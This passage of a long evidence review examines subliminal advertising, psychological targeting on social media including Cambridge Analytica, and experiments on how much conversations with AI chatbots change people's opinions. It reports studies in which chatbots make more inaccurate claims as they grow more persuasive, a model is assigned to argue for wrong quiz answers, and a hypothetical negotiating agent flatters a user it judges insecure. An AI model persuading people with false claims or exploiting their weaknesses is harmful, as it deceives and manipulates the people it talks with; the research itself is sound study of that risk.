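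On average, the hidden messages shifted choices by 0.0045 of a standard deviation, almost exactly zero, with a margin of error from about −0.06 to 0.07. But the results varied more than chance could easily explain, so Trappey removed two strongly negative ones and recalculated the average, which rose to 0.117, equivalent to a correlation of 0.0585. Later writers often quote this correlation, rounded to 0.059 or 0.06, without mentioning that it depends on leaving out two results.

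Removing the two results is hard to defend. They came from a 1987 study of hidden sexual images, whose two other results stayed in the analysis, and dropping only negative values was bound to raise the average. The total of 3,565 participants also seems to count many people more than once, because one group of 106 supplied ten results and another of 425 supplied four. If so, there were closer to 1,300 participants, and the margin of error should be wider than the one Trappey gives.

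A correlation of 0.0585 sounds tiny. Squared, it means that about 0.34 per cent of the variation in people's choices is associated with the hidden message. Trappey also translated the correlation into percentages, with 53 per cent of people who received the message choosing the product, against 47 per cent of the others. These percentages come from a formula that assumes two groups of equal size and a product that half of all participants choose, not from the results of any study. If only a tenth of participants chose the product, the same correlation would mean about 11.8 per cent against 8.2 per cent.

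Many shops would welcome either gap. The correlation of 0.06 is nearly twice that of the hypothetical supermarket whisper, and about twice the figure Trappey gives for aspirin's effect on heart attacks, so its small size doesn't settle the case against subliminal advertising. The stronger evidence is that the full set of results averages zero and that nobody has shown a gap of this size among ordinary shoppers.

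Some people could still be affected even if the average effect is zero. Most of Trappey's results came from images hidden in advertisements and shown once, much like the ones Key claimed to see. They are weak evidence of how a brand name flashed repeatedly affects people who want what the brand sells.

### Iced tea for thirsty people

Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary’s fantasies*, tested that possibility. In their first experiment, while people did a visual task on a computer, it flashed a hidden string of letters 25 times, for 23 milliseconds each time. One group was shown "Lipton Ice", a brand of iced tea, and the other "Npeic Tol". Everyone then chose on screen between Lipton Ice and a well-known mineral water, said how likely they were to drink each brand, and rated their thirst.

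The hidden name made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were thirsty. Thirsty people might differ from others in many ways, so in the second experiment the researchers gave half of the participants a salty sweet to make them thirsty, and the result was the same.

They proposed that the flashes made the name come to mind more easily. Someone who doesn't want a drink has no use for the name, and a brand as famous as Coca-Cola already comes to mind easily. If this is right, the flashes steer thirty people from one drink to another and don't affect the rest of the audience. Vicary, too, had said that his messages reached only receptive viewers.

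The experiments had two weaknesses. Participants chose a drink on a screen without getting or paying for it. Some may also have glimpsed the name, because people in other studies have detected words shown for only 17 milliseconds. The researchers checked visibility by asking a separate group to report the word, which is a less sensitive test than a guessing task.

In *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain*, Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues (2009) addressed both problems. They invented two logos for dextrose pills, which people in Germany take to help them concentrate. Participants played a computer game that flashed one of the logos 24 times in each two-minute round, for 10 milliseconds each time. During breaks, they could eat pills from two bowls, each marked with one of the logos. In a 50-trial guessing task afterwards, participants on average could not tell which logo had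 appeared.

Tired players ate more pills from the bowl with the flashed logo, but rested players did not. The study measured what people actually ate, and each logo was flashed to half of the players, so a prettier design can't explain the result. But the researchers analysed only 61 people, 40 of whom rated themselves more rested than tired. They also didn't make anyone tired, whereas the Dutch team had made people thirsty. They acknowledged that tiredness might make people more open to any hidden stimulus, even one unrelated to concentration.

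A 2005 experiment by Piotr Winkielman and colleagues produced a more dramatic result with hidden faces. Scientific American reported that thirsty volunteers drank more than twice as much of a lemon-lime drink after hidden smiles as after hidden frowns. Volunteers who were not thirsty showed no effect. The experiment had only 39 participants, and only some of them were thirsty.

### A simulated shop, a theatre and a failed replication

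Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, tested whether the effect would survive more realistic conditions. Hidden flashes of a less popular brand raised thirsty people's intention to buy it, even against the market leader. In another study, the flashes also affected thirsty people's choices in a simulated shop. The effect disappeared when people chose 15 minutes after the flashes, which is a shorter delay than most advertisements have to work over.

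A warning may also weaken the effect. The British Psychological Society describes a 2013 experiment by a group that included Karremans and Stroebe, in which telling people about the hidden messages seemed to protect them. The society cautions that the link between the warning and the decision was unusually obvious, so a general warning might be less effective.

In 2015 the BBC tried the method on a live audience with Wolfgang Stroebe's guidance. The BBC's *Does subliminal advertising actually work?* describes how 98 volunteers ate crisps to make them thirsty, then sat in a theatre, split into two groups by red or black blindfolds. They heard a three-minute clip of a spy drama twice, and each group watched it once while the other was blindfolded. In one showing, the word "Lipton" flashed for 10 milliseconds every five seconds. The volunteers then chose between Lipton iced tea and mineral water.

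People who had received the flashes chose Lipton slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. When the organisers left out people who would always or never choose Lipton, the control group chose it slightly more often. The blindfolds were a clever way to give both groups the same room and film, but the test was small. With about 49 people in each group and a drink that half of them would normally choose, it could reliably detect only a gap of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting the gap between 47 and 53 per cent would take more than 1,000 people in each group. Many volunteers also said they weren't thirsty, despite the crisps.

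Researchers at the University of Würzburg in Germany tried more directly to repeat the thirst effect and reported their results at a conference in 2024. *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, by Huestegge, describes two experiments that used the hidden name of a familiar drink. The first tested 230 people, some thirsty and some not, and some of the results hinted at an effect. In the second, the team made all 146 participants as thirsty as possible, and the hidden name had no effect on which product they chose.

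This is the best reason to doubt the Dutch finding, because the second experiment focused on the people who should have been most susceptible. It could still have missed a modest effect. If the two groups were equal in size and half of people would normally choose the drink, the experiment would usually detect a gap of 23 percentage points but often miss one of 10.

Hidden stimuli also failed to trigger a habit that people had just practised hundreds of times. *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception* (Höhmann, Jocham and Skora, 2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to accept or reject pictures of ice cream by responding to symbols. The researchers then changed which ice creams earned points. People often reverted to their old responses when the symbols were visible, but when the symbols were masked, the 75 people in the analysis responded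 at chance and showed no tendency towards the habit. Pressing a key for a symbol differs from choosing a drink, but a well-practised response should have been easy to influence unconsciously.

### How a run of positive papers can mislead

The brand-name studies belonged to a larger field that soon lost much of its credibility. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences containing words about old age. The students could see the words, so the experiment was not subliminal, but they supposedly did not realise that the words had affected them. Hundreds of studies then used other cues, such as words about money or God, to influence behaviour.

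In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking experiment with more people and automatic timing, and found no effect. In a further experiment they told some of the staff to expect slow walking, and the old-age words slowed only the people tested by those staff. Bargh replied that his own staff had not known which students had read which words. That would answer the suspicion that staff expectations produced his result, but it doesn't explain why Doyen's team found no effect with automatic timing.

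*Elderly Priming*, by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack on Replication Index, explains why the finding had seemed so secure. Bargh's two experiments had 30 participants each and found very large effects, of 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations. Schimmack's estimate from the studies published by 2012 is 0.42, with a margin of error that includes zero. Even if 0.42 were correct, an experiment with 30 people would reach statistical significance only about one time in five, and two in a row would both do so about one time in 25.

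Small samples mislead because only exaggerated results can reach statistical significance. Suppose a hidden brand name raises the share of people who choose a drink from 47 to 53 per cent. An experiment with 30 people in each group needs a gap of about 25 points to reach significance. Most experiments of that size would find no significant effect, and any that did would overstate it at least fourfold. If journals publish only the successes, the effect will look far larger than it is. Another priming researcher's laboratory tried and failed to repeat the walking study, and at least one such failure went unpublished.

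Added conditions give researchers more chances to find a significant result. If a hidden message does nothing overall, they can check whether it worked on thirsty people, tired people or some other group. Even when there is no effect, five independent checks at the usual 5 per cent threshold will produce at least one significant result about 23 per cent of the time. A researcher who finds one may sincerely believe that it shows when the effect occurs.

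This happened with the walking study. In 1998 a Dutch team found that words about old age slowed people by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant. But people who had also judged an elderly woman, the Dutch Queen Mother, walked faster, and this became the paper's main finding. Schimmack describes several later papers that also failed to find Bargh's basic effect but reported success under some new condition. Bargh later cited them as support for the basic effect. In preregistered studies, the average effect of this kind of priming was 0.02 standard deviations.

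Findings on hidden brand names are similarly conditional. In *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, Bustin, Jones and colleagues (2015) briefly showed 140 people online either "Red Bull" or the same letters rearranged. Seeing the brand name slightly raised people's stated intention to order the drink overall, but not among those who scored low on sensation seeking, a taste for novelty and risk. The evidence for that difference was weak and only just reached significance. The researchers could not control how long the words stayed on participants' screens, and their only check on visibility was to ask people what they had seen.

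### What defenders can reply

Thirst is better supported than most proposed conditions for subliminal influence. Karremans and colleagues predicted its role from a theory, then confirmed the prediction by making people thirsty. Other laboratories later found related effects. Veltkamp, Custers and Aarts (2010) concluded from several of these studies that Vicary's ideas were "partly right after all". Before the thirst studies, Kachelski and colleagues had argued that subliminal persuasion was less far-fetched than sceptics supposed.

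Defenders can also explain the earlier failures. If a hidden message affects only people who want the product, averaging their results with everyone else's shrinks the effect. When a quarter of the participants are thirsty, a 12-point effect on them becomes 3 points overall, too little for any of these experiments to detect. The BBC's volunteers may not have been thirsty enough. And Bargh was trying to slow people's walking with visible words, which is a stranger effect than making a familiar drink come to mind.

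All of this is reasonable, and it implies that a large experiment on thirsty people, with a proper guessing task to check visibility, should find the effect. Würzburg's second experiment came closest to this design and did not find it, but reliably detecting a 10-point gap would take about 400 thirsty people in each group. If such a trial succeeded, advertisers would still have to overcome the 15-minute delay and find the right length of flash for every screen.

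### Open persuasion as the larger AI risk

In August 2026 Schimmack applied this record to AI in *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?*, published on Replication Index. He was responding to a paper on ethical guidelines for AI agents that negotiate on someone's behalf. The paper warned that these agents might exploit unconscious influence, and it cited Bargh's 1996 study. Schimmack objects that the evidence for this danger is weak and asks why an AI agent would need hidden messages at all.

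A seller can influence a buyer by openly describing an offer as scarce, safe or prestigious, even when the buyer understands every word. An AI agent could go further by learning which arguments appeal to a particular person. It could then choose what to emphasise, flatter the person, build trust or create urgency. Schimmack considers such personalised persuasion more plausible, and potentially more consequential, than anything subliminal.

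Schimmack's comparison fits the older evidence, since open advertisements sold far more than hidden ones in the television experiment of the late 1950s. But the failure of hidden messages does not show that AI is good at open persuasion, and he offers no measurements of that.

Open persuasion can also hide why a person received a particular message. A negotiator may notice that an AI agent is flattering her without knowing that it chose flattery because her earlier messages suggested she was insecure. A rule against subliminal techniques would not help her find this out.

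## Psychological targeting on social media, 2012 to 2024

With psychological targeting, people can see the message but may not know that an advertiser chose it to suit their personality. The method became notorious in 2018, when the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Experiments suggest that matching advertisements to personality can raise sales a little. Nobody has shown that such targeting changed the result of an election, and Cambridge Analytica's methods seem to have been ordinary and not very accurate.

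### From Likes to a matched message

An advertiser uses software to predict people's personality traits from what they do online. The advertiser then writes different versions of a message for people who score high or low on a trait, and pays a platform to show each version to the right group. Every stage loses some accuracy.

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) showed in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* that personal traits could be predicted from Facebook Likes, which record the pages and topics a user has approved of. More than 58,000 volunteers shared their Likes and took psychological tests. According to *Toward Psychoinformatics*, the Likes predicted sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes in more than 80 per cent of cases. Personality was harder to predict. For the five traits that psychologists most often measure, which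 include extraversion and openness to experience, predictions correlated with test scores at 0.29 to 0.43.

A correlation of 0.40 means that the predictions account for 16 per cent of the variation in test scores. If an advertiser used these predictions to divide people into a more outgoing half and a less outgoing half, it would put about 63 per cent of them in the correct half, compared with 50 per cent by chance. More than a third would therefore get the wrong version of the advertisement.

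The test scores are imperfect too, because they come from people's descriptions of themselves. Likes can also change meaning. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) points out that liking *Game of Thrones* might have been a good sign of introversion in 2011 but a poor one after the series became popular. The copywriter then has to guess what introverts find appealing, and the introverts have to notice the advertisement.

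Political campaigns have another reason to doubt the method. They often already know which party someone favours and how regularly the person votes, so a personality score is useful only if it adds to that information.

### What Cambridge Analytica took and what it claimed

Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, ran a Facebook app called thisisyourdigitallife, which included a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used the app. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about their users' friends, unless the friends had blocked this in their privacy settings. By Facebook's estimate, the app gathered data on up to 87 million people.

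In June 2014 Kogan's company agreed to sell the data, or predictions based on it, to SCL Elections, the group that included Cambridge Analytica. The company eventually supplied data on about 30 million American voters. These details come from a letter to Parliament from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020).

The company claimed in its marketing material to have "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". The ICO thought this might be exaggerated. It compiled a partial list of the company's data sets as of September 2015, and someone who appeared in all of them would have had roughly 4,100 data points. The Facebook data covered at most 30 million people, so no more than that could have appeared in every data set. About 3,500 of the 4,100 points were consumer data that anyone could buy.

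Executives also boasted to undercover reporters from Channel 4 that their research had been key to Donald Trump's 2016 victory. But Gizmodo reports that former clients, including the Trump campaign, called the company's personality profiles overpriced and worthless. Executives had admitted to the *New York Times* that they did not use psychographics, their term for personality profiling, in the Trump campaign (Morris, 2018, *Fortune*).

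Kogan was equally dismissive, telling MPs that the personality scores he had supplied were "highly inaccurate" and that Facebook's own tools could target advertisements without them, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data given to Cambridge Analytica ‘highly inaccurate’*. He told AdExchanger that he had got all five traits right for about 1 per cent of users and all five wrong for 5 or 6 per cent. If mistakes on different traits are independent, those figures fit an accuracy of a little over 40 per cent on each trait. That would be slightly better than guessing if he sorted people into high, middle and low, but worse than guessing if he used only high and low.

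None of these witnesses was neutral. The company exaggerated to win clients, much as Ernest Dichter had. After the scandal, when it had reason to sound harmless, it described its results as "just above random guessing", according to MIT Technology Review. Trump's staff wanted credit for winning, and Kogan would face less blame if his data were useless. The ICO's evidence is more valuable because it includes what employees wrote to one another before they had to defend themselves in public.

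### What the Information Commissioner found

The ICO's investigators examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents to work out how the company had turned personal data into predictions. The company had relied mostly on free, widely used software libraries. Its staff tried many standard models and kept whichever predicted best, which is normal practice in data science. The ICO saw no sign that the company had technology of its own.

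The models had some success with the people whose data trained them. The ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else, since a model can partly memorise its training examples. Some employees doubted the predictions and worried that the company was publicly claiming more than it could do.

The company used its scores to find clusters of similar people whom a campaign could target. The ICO suspected that some of Kogan's data, or predictions from it, had helped to target advertisements in the 2016 presidential election, but it could not determine which data any part of a campaign had used. The ICO's suspicion doesn't quite match the executives' statement about the Trump campaign, although the company also worked for other candidates and could have used the data without the personality scores.

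The ICO also concluded that Kogan's data could not have been used in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, because the data Cambridge Analytica received described American voters. The company did limited work for the campaign group Leave.EU, but with membership data from the UK Independence Party. Several newspapers and politicians treated the ICO's conclusion as clearing everyone involved. Byline Times (2020) objected that the ICO's letter covered a limited set of questions and that informed critics had never made the allegation it supposedly refuted.

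The investigation examined how organisations handled data and did not measure whether anyone's vote changed. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, had said in 2018 that "we may never know" whether people had been unknowingly influenced. She is quoted in *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018), published by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, not the consultancy of the same name. In a separate inquiry, the US Senate Intelligence Committee reported that it could not obtain the company's internal communications because the British authorities had seized them. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Denham later told MPs that the committee had not asked her office for the evidence.

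### A week of altered news feeds

Facebook had already tested whether it could affect its users' emotions without telling them. For a week in January 2012, it changed the news feeds of 689,003 people. It hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance, depending on the user, of being hidden on a given viewing of the feed. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts, chosen at random.

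Adam Kramer of Facebook and two researchers from Cornell University, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in every thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When people saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. The participants wrote 122 million words that week, or about 177 each, so the largest change was less than a fifth of a word per person.

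The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. The experiment could detect them because each group had around 155,000 people. Hiding positive posts also made people write about 3 per cent fewer words overall, which is easier to notice than the change in tone.

Kramer and his colleagues interpreted the results as emotions spreading from one person to another, but they counted words and did not measure feelings. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. The researchers also argued that even the smallest effect mattered at Facebook's scale, where it would have altered hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. That may be true, but those expressions would have been spread across an enormous number of users, so the total doesn't show that anyone became noticeably sadder.

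### Personality-matched advertisements

The best-known evidence for psychological targeting comes from three advertising campaigns run by Matz and colleagues. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers targeted people by single Likes that tended to go with a trait, such as "Stargate" for introversion and "Making People Laugh" for extraversion.

The first campaign, for a beauty retailer, had some advertisements written for introverted women and others for extraverted women, and showed both kinds to both audiences. The second, for a crossword app, did the same with openness to experience instead of extraversion. The third promoted a puzzle game to an audience that was already mostly introverted. It compared the company's usual message, "Ready? FIRE!", with a gentler one that began "Phew! Hard day?"

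| Product | Response to matched or tailored message, per 100,000 people reached | Response to the other message | Extra responses | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products (purchases) | 15 | 10 | 5 | 54 per cent |
| Crossword app (installs) | 661 | 507 | 154 | 30 per cent |
| Puzzle game (installs) | 374 | 324 | 50 | 15 per cent |

The 54 per cent increase for beauty products that made headlines amounts to 53 extra purchases for every million women reached. Matching still helped the retailer, which spent about £8 on advertising per purchase with matched advertisements and almost £13 with mismatched ones. Matz and colleagues think their results understate the possible effect, because an advertiser with someone's full history of Likes could predict personality better than they could from a single Like.

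Dean Eckles and colleagues objected in 2018 that these comparisons were not properly randomised. The researchers chose each audience, but Facebook's delivery system determined which members saw which advertisement, and it is designed to reach people who are likely to respond. If the system showed a quiet advertisement mainly to women who often buy cosmetics online, and a lively one mainly to women who enjoy party videos, the quiet advertisement would sell more even if its wording made no difference. Braun and Schwartz (2024) describe the same problem in the tests that platforms offer to advertisers, and explain why the platforms have little incentive to fix it.

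This objection leaves the cause of the beauty result uncertain, but it does not refute the result. Introverts made 121 purchases after the matched advertisements and 62 after the mismatched ones, while extraverts made 117 and 90. If the delivery system caused the whole difference, it must have found better customers for the introverted advertisements in the introverted audience and for the extraverted advertisements in the extraverted audience. That is possible, since the system learns separately how people respond to each advertisement.

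The crossword result is weaker. Matching had a significant effect on installs only among people low in openness, and in that audience the matched advertisement reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one 8,926. This imbalance makes it harder to trust that the two groups were comparable, although groups of different sizes can be. In the puzzle campaign, the gentler message might have been a better advertisement for anyone, although Matz and colleagues report further analysis suggesting that this was not the whole explanation.

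### How hard it is to change a vote

An advert that can sell a crossword app may not be able to change a vote, which can require someone to abandon a political party. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments on American campaigns with nine of their own. Campaigns contacted some voters and not others, usually by post, by telephone or at the door, and researchers compared whom the two groups supported.

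In the earlier experiments, contacting voters in the last two months of a general election raised support for a candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that a campaign persuades about one in 800 voters, and the most optimistic figure they thought the evidence could support was one in 175. Their own experiments, which used face-to-face conversations, also found an average effect of about zero.

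They argue that by the end of a campaign, most voters have already heard what they care to know and can rely on the party label for the rest. Their other findings fit this explanation. Contact had clearer effects in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. It also seemed to work months before a general election, but the effect had faded by polling day.

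Some targeting did work. Working America, the organisation behind the nine new experiments, ran trials early in the campaign to find out which voters could be persuaded. In one state, choosing voters this way produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing them by polling and intuition, according to Kalla and Broockman's summary for campaigns. The method measured voters' responses and did not need a theory of their personalities.

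The older experiments are less informative about social media, because only two of them tested online advertisements near a general election. Ben Tappin and colleagues studied political microtargeting more directly in 2023. According to MIT News' *Study*, they first showed some of more than 23,000 people video advertisements about either an immigration bill or universal basic income. A computer model learned which advertisements worked best on which people. In a second round, more than 5,000 people each received an advertisement the model had chosen for them, the one that had done best overall, a random one, or only basic information.

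In one experiment, which tested advertisements for one policy at a time, choosing an advertisement for each person by a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70 per cent more persuasive than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Adding more characteristics, such as age and moral values, did not increase the advantage. The advantage varied considerably between the two policies tested and was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, concluded that targeting was often a good idea but "clearly not mind control".

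The 70 per cent is a relative figure from people who had agreed to watch a video and answer questions about a policy. A campaign on Facebook would rarely learn how its audience voted, whereas a company, as Rand points out, can see who bought its goods and keep adjusting its targeting. Political campaigns increasingly test advertisements in surveys instead. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 such experiments from 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements. Language models can now write a separate message for each person, but *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports no clear advantage over a single generic message.

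### When a small effect could decide an election

Suppose a campaign reaches a million voters just before an election and raises its share of their votes by 0.13 percentage points, the average from the earlier field experiments. It gains 1,300 votes. The gap between the candidates changes by 2,600 if those people would otherwise have voted for the opponent, or by 1,300 if they would have stayed at home.

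George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so either change could have decided that election if all million voters had lived in Florida. If the campaign had targeted a million voters spread evenly over 50 states, it would have gained 26 votes in each. In a state where six million people vote, a lead of one percentage point is 60,000 votes, about 23 times the change of 2,600.

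The effect of personality matching is only what it adds to an ordinary advertisement. If it made the advertisements 50 percent more effective, roughly as it did for the beauty products, it would add 650 votes per million people reached. The opposing campaign might also be using it, and then only the difference between the two campaigns' gains would affect the result.

This assumes that the effect is 0.13 points, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 2,900 votes per million to a gain of 5,500. Researchers would need more than two million voters in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably in a close race. Nobody ran such an experiment on Cambridge Analytica's advertisements in 2016, and the election results alone can't show whether the advertisements had a small effect. The evidence makes it very unlikely that the company controlled large numbers of voters, but doesn't rule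 out that it swayed some.

### Data, secrecy and votes

Much of the anger at Facebook in March 2018 depended on the idea that the data had helped elect Trump, as Morris observed at the time. People complained that the company had taken personal data without consent, that it had targeted voters in secret, and that it could change their votes. Only the third complaint depends on whether the targeting worked.

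The complaint about consent is the best supported. The 300,000 people who used Kogan's app had at least authorised it, but most of the 87 million whose data it collected had not. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000 without having to prove that anyone had voted differently. WiredGov's *ICO reports on data in political campaigning* (2018) gives the ICO's grounds as a "lack of transparency and security issues". Facebook appealed, then dropped the appeal in a settlement and paid in full.

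The data also proved hard to get back. In April 2017 Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, certified in writing to Facebook that all of it had been destroyed. The ICO later found that staff were unsure how thorough the deletion had been, and that people connected with the case had kept data in personal email accounts. This left people's information at risk of being leaked or misused, however poorly it predicted their personalities.

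Secrecy was a problem in the news-feed experiment too. Facebook's users had accepted a general data policy, but nobody told them about the experiment or gave them a way to refuse. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the American rules on research with human subjects. Still, Verma, the editor of the journal that published the study, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent. This objection would apply even if the experiment had found no effect.

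A voter who doesn't know that a campaign has profiled her can't object to the profiling or correct the campaign's mistakes. Denham (2020), in *Elizabeth Denham on the conclusion of the ICO’s investigation*, described a world that affected many people but that few knew about. Telling people they are being targeted may not weaken the advertisements, however. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes experiments with real political advertisements from Facebook, some matched to participants' openness to experience. The matched advertisements kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. The experiments measured how persuasive the advertisements were, not how anyone voted, but they suggest that disclosure is easier to defend as something voters are owed than as protection from influence.

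## How far conversations with AI change people's minds

Unlike a microtargeted advertisement, a chatbot can answer objections. In experiments that pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot, a conversation of about ten minutes shifts their opinions by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, and part of the shift lasts at least a month. But in a 2026 field experiment on ordinary use, a chatbot hardly changed people's views after eight weeks of working its arguments into conversations they had begun for other reasons.

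### From conspiracy theories to 707 political issues

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that people who discussed a conspiracy theory with GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, believed it less afterwards, and that the change was still there two months later. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that belief fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. One team found that such conversations reduced belief even when people thought they were talking to a human, so the effect can't depend entirely on a special trust in machines.

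*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a debate experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, found that the model was more likely than a human opponent to win people's agreement when it had personal information about them. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined a small number of early studies and found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. The results varied with the model, the topic and the design of the conversation, so the average is a poor guide to the newest systems.

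The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, then ran a much larger study with several universities. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and reported 76,977 participants across three experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the number of participants at more than 42,000. The figures may differ because some people took part more than once.

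Participants were British adults recruited online for a fixed fee. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the policy again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, opinion moved 9.4 points further among people who had the conversations than in the control group, and 15.2 points further among those who initially disagreed. A 10-point shift takes someone from mild disagreement, at 40, to the midpoint, and an average shift of that size doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

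A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. A 200-word message written by the same kind of model moved people by 6 or 7 points, and the conversations moved them about 3 points more. Some of that gain may have come from the back-and-forth, and some from a nine-minute conversation having room for more arguments. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, so the effect of the exchange itself is less certain than the effect of the whole conversation.

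### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the size of the models, their training and their instructions, and compared the gains:

| Change | Shift without it (points) | Added shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 8.6 | 3.5 |
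| Software that picks the most persuasive reply, on open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same software on commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same further training. Among commercial models, which each developer trains in its own way, size made no reliable difference. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 increased its persuasiveness by more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

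The researchers trained the reply-picking software, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a given reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one the reward model rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest models therefore won't stop someone from building a persuasive chatbot with a smaller one. Training models to imitate successful conversations, by contrast, brought no detectable gain.

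The researchers also gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, most based on theories of persuasion. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Two well-known techniques, moral reframing (fitting an argument to the listener's moral values) and deep canvassing (in which a campaigner draws out a voter's own experiences), did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

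### Champion debaters against a faster writer

The success of the factual instructions suggests that these conversations work because a model can answer any objection with several relevant claims at once, and can keep doing so for as long as the person keeps typing. In the 2025 study, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by comparing newer models with people who had good reason to try hard. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight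 hours. The AI systems moved it by about 13 points.

The debaters typed replies of 54 words in about a minute and a half, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second. So the researchers gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, but the coaching didn't significantly improve their performance. In the same study, the researchers also limited one version of the AI to the debaters' length and speed. This version did no better than the debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 without those limits.

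Slowing the AI also lowered people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned, by about 12 points each. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by roughly half as much. This fits the idea that AI persuades mainly through the information it provides. But slowing the AI changed the length and speed of its messages as well as the number of claims it made. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which supports the explanation but doesn't rule out effects of length or speed. An experiment that varied only the number of claims, with length and speed held constant, would be more convincing.

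### More claims, and more false ones

In the 2025 study, a fact-checking model rated 81 per cent of the chatbots' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

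The researchers estimated the effect of combining all the most effective methods. The average shift would rise from 9.4 points to 15.9, and the number of claims per conversation from 5.6 to 22.1. The share of claims that were inaccurate would rise from 16 to 29.7 per cent. On those averages, a conversation would contain six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, and about fifteen accurate claims instead of about five.

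The falsehoods did not necessarily make the chatbots more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model under pressure to produce more claims may run out of good ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from the 2026 experiments, in which accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of inaccurate claims was also almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up.

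It is hard to say whether a change of political opinion left someone worse off, because there is no correct answer to check it against, but a quiz avoids this problem. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid 888 people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Most of them chatted during the quiz with either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question, and paid human persuaders when they succeeded.

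| Who tried to persuade the quiz taker | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right one | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0 per cent | 62.4 per cent |
| Claude | 82.4 per cent | 55.1 per cent |
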